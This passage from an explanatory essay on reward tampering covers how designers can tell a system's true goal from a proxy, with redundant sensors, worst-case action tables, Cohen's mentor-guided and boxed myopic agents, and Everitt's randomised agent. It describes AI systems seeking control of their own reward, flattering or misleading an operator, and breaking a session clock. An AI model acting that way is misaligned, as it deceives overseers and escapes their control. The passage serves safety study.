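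The preparations can partly reveal the goal, because some steps serve one goal while hindering another. The sailor, for example, is unlikely to sign a ten-year lease on a shop. It is also unclear how much the work towards very different goals overlaps. The most informative test would be to offer the final aim itself, such as a boat that is ready to sail. If a system might want control of its own reward, designers will be less willing to run this test than any other.

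### What can a designer do?

For the robot in the shower, the obvious remedy is an independent measurement, such as asking a person in the kitchen. Under the majority rule, protecting against one faulty source takes three sources, and protecting against three takes seven. Instruments may be cheap, but careful human judgements take time. The extra sources also create a new candidate goal, since a controller with three thermometers might aim to keep the room at 20 or to keep at least two thermometers reading 20. These goals now lead to different behaviour only if something disturbs two thermometers at once, so the designer has made them harder, but not impossible, to separate.

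Another response is to choose an action that is acceptable under every remaining candidate. The example with the heating pad gives these values per hour:

| Action | Goal is the temperature | Goal is the reading | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the house | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Warm only the sensor | −0.01 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Heating the house has the best worst case. It gives up 0.29 points an hour if the reading was the goal, a loss that would matter little to the household. But the choice depends on the list of candidate goals. If we add a perverse goal that awards a point for every hour the house is not at 20 degrees, heating the house has a worst case of −0.3 and doing nothing becomes the best choice. Since every target has rivals, the designer has to decide which of them to include.

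Cohen has designed an idealised agent that works in a similar way. It considers the worst outcome predicted by any reasonably plausible model of the world, and asks a human mentor to act when all its options look bad. In time it should do at least as well as the mentor. However, it takes up the mentor's time and misses good but unfamiliar actions that one of the models predicts will go badly.

Everitt and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among the states with high observed reward instead of always taking the highest. If the robot can stay in any state, good states are plentiful and a fraction k of all states are corrupt, its average regret is at most

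1 − (1 − √k)²

This is about 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt, but 0.53 if 10% are. The agent also gives up some reward when no states are corrupt, because by design it doesn't always choose the best state.

Finally, the designer can try to keep the system in situations where the candidate goals coincide. For a thermostat, putting the sensor out of reach of lamps may be enough. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) addresses the concern that a reinforcement learner has an incentive to gain power over its own reward. The paper proposes sealing the learner in a room with a human operator and having it maximize only the reward it receives before the door opens. The learner can still use what it learned in earlier sessions, but a plan to control the outside world would pay off too late to add to that reward.

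Such a system could still flatter or mislead the operator to get more reward. The designer must also ensure the system can't keep the session going. Cohen describes a learner that cares about the next hour but could break the clock within an hour and a half. The main drawback is that the system can benefit the outside world only through what the operator understands and carries out of the room. That may be acceptable for a system that gives scientific advice, but not for one that runs a power grid. There, the designer would have to rely on independent measurements and cautious choices instead.
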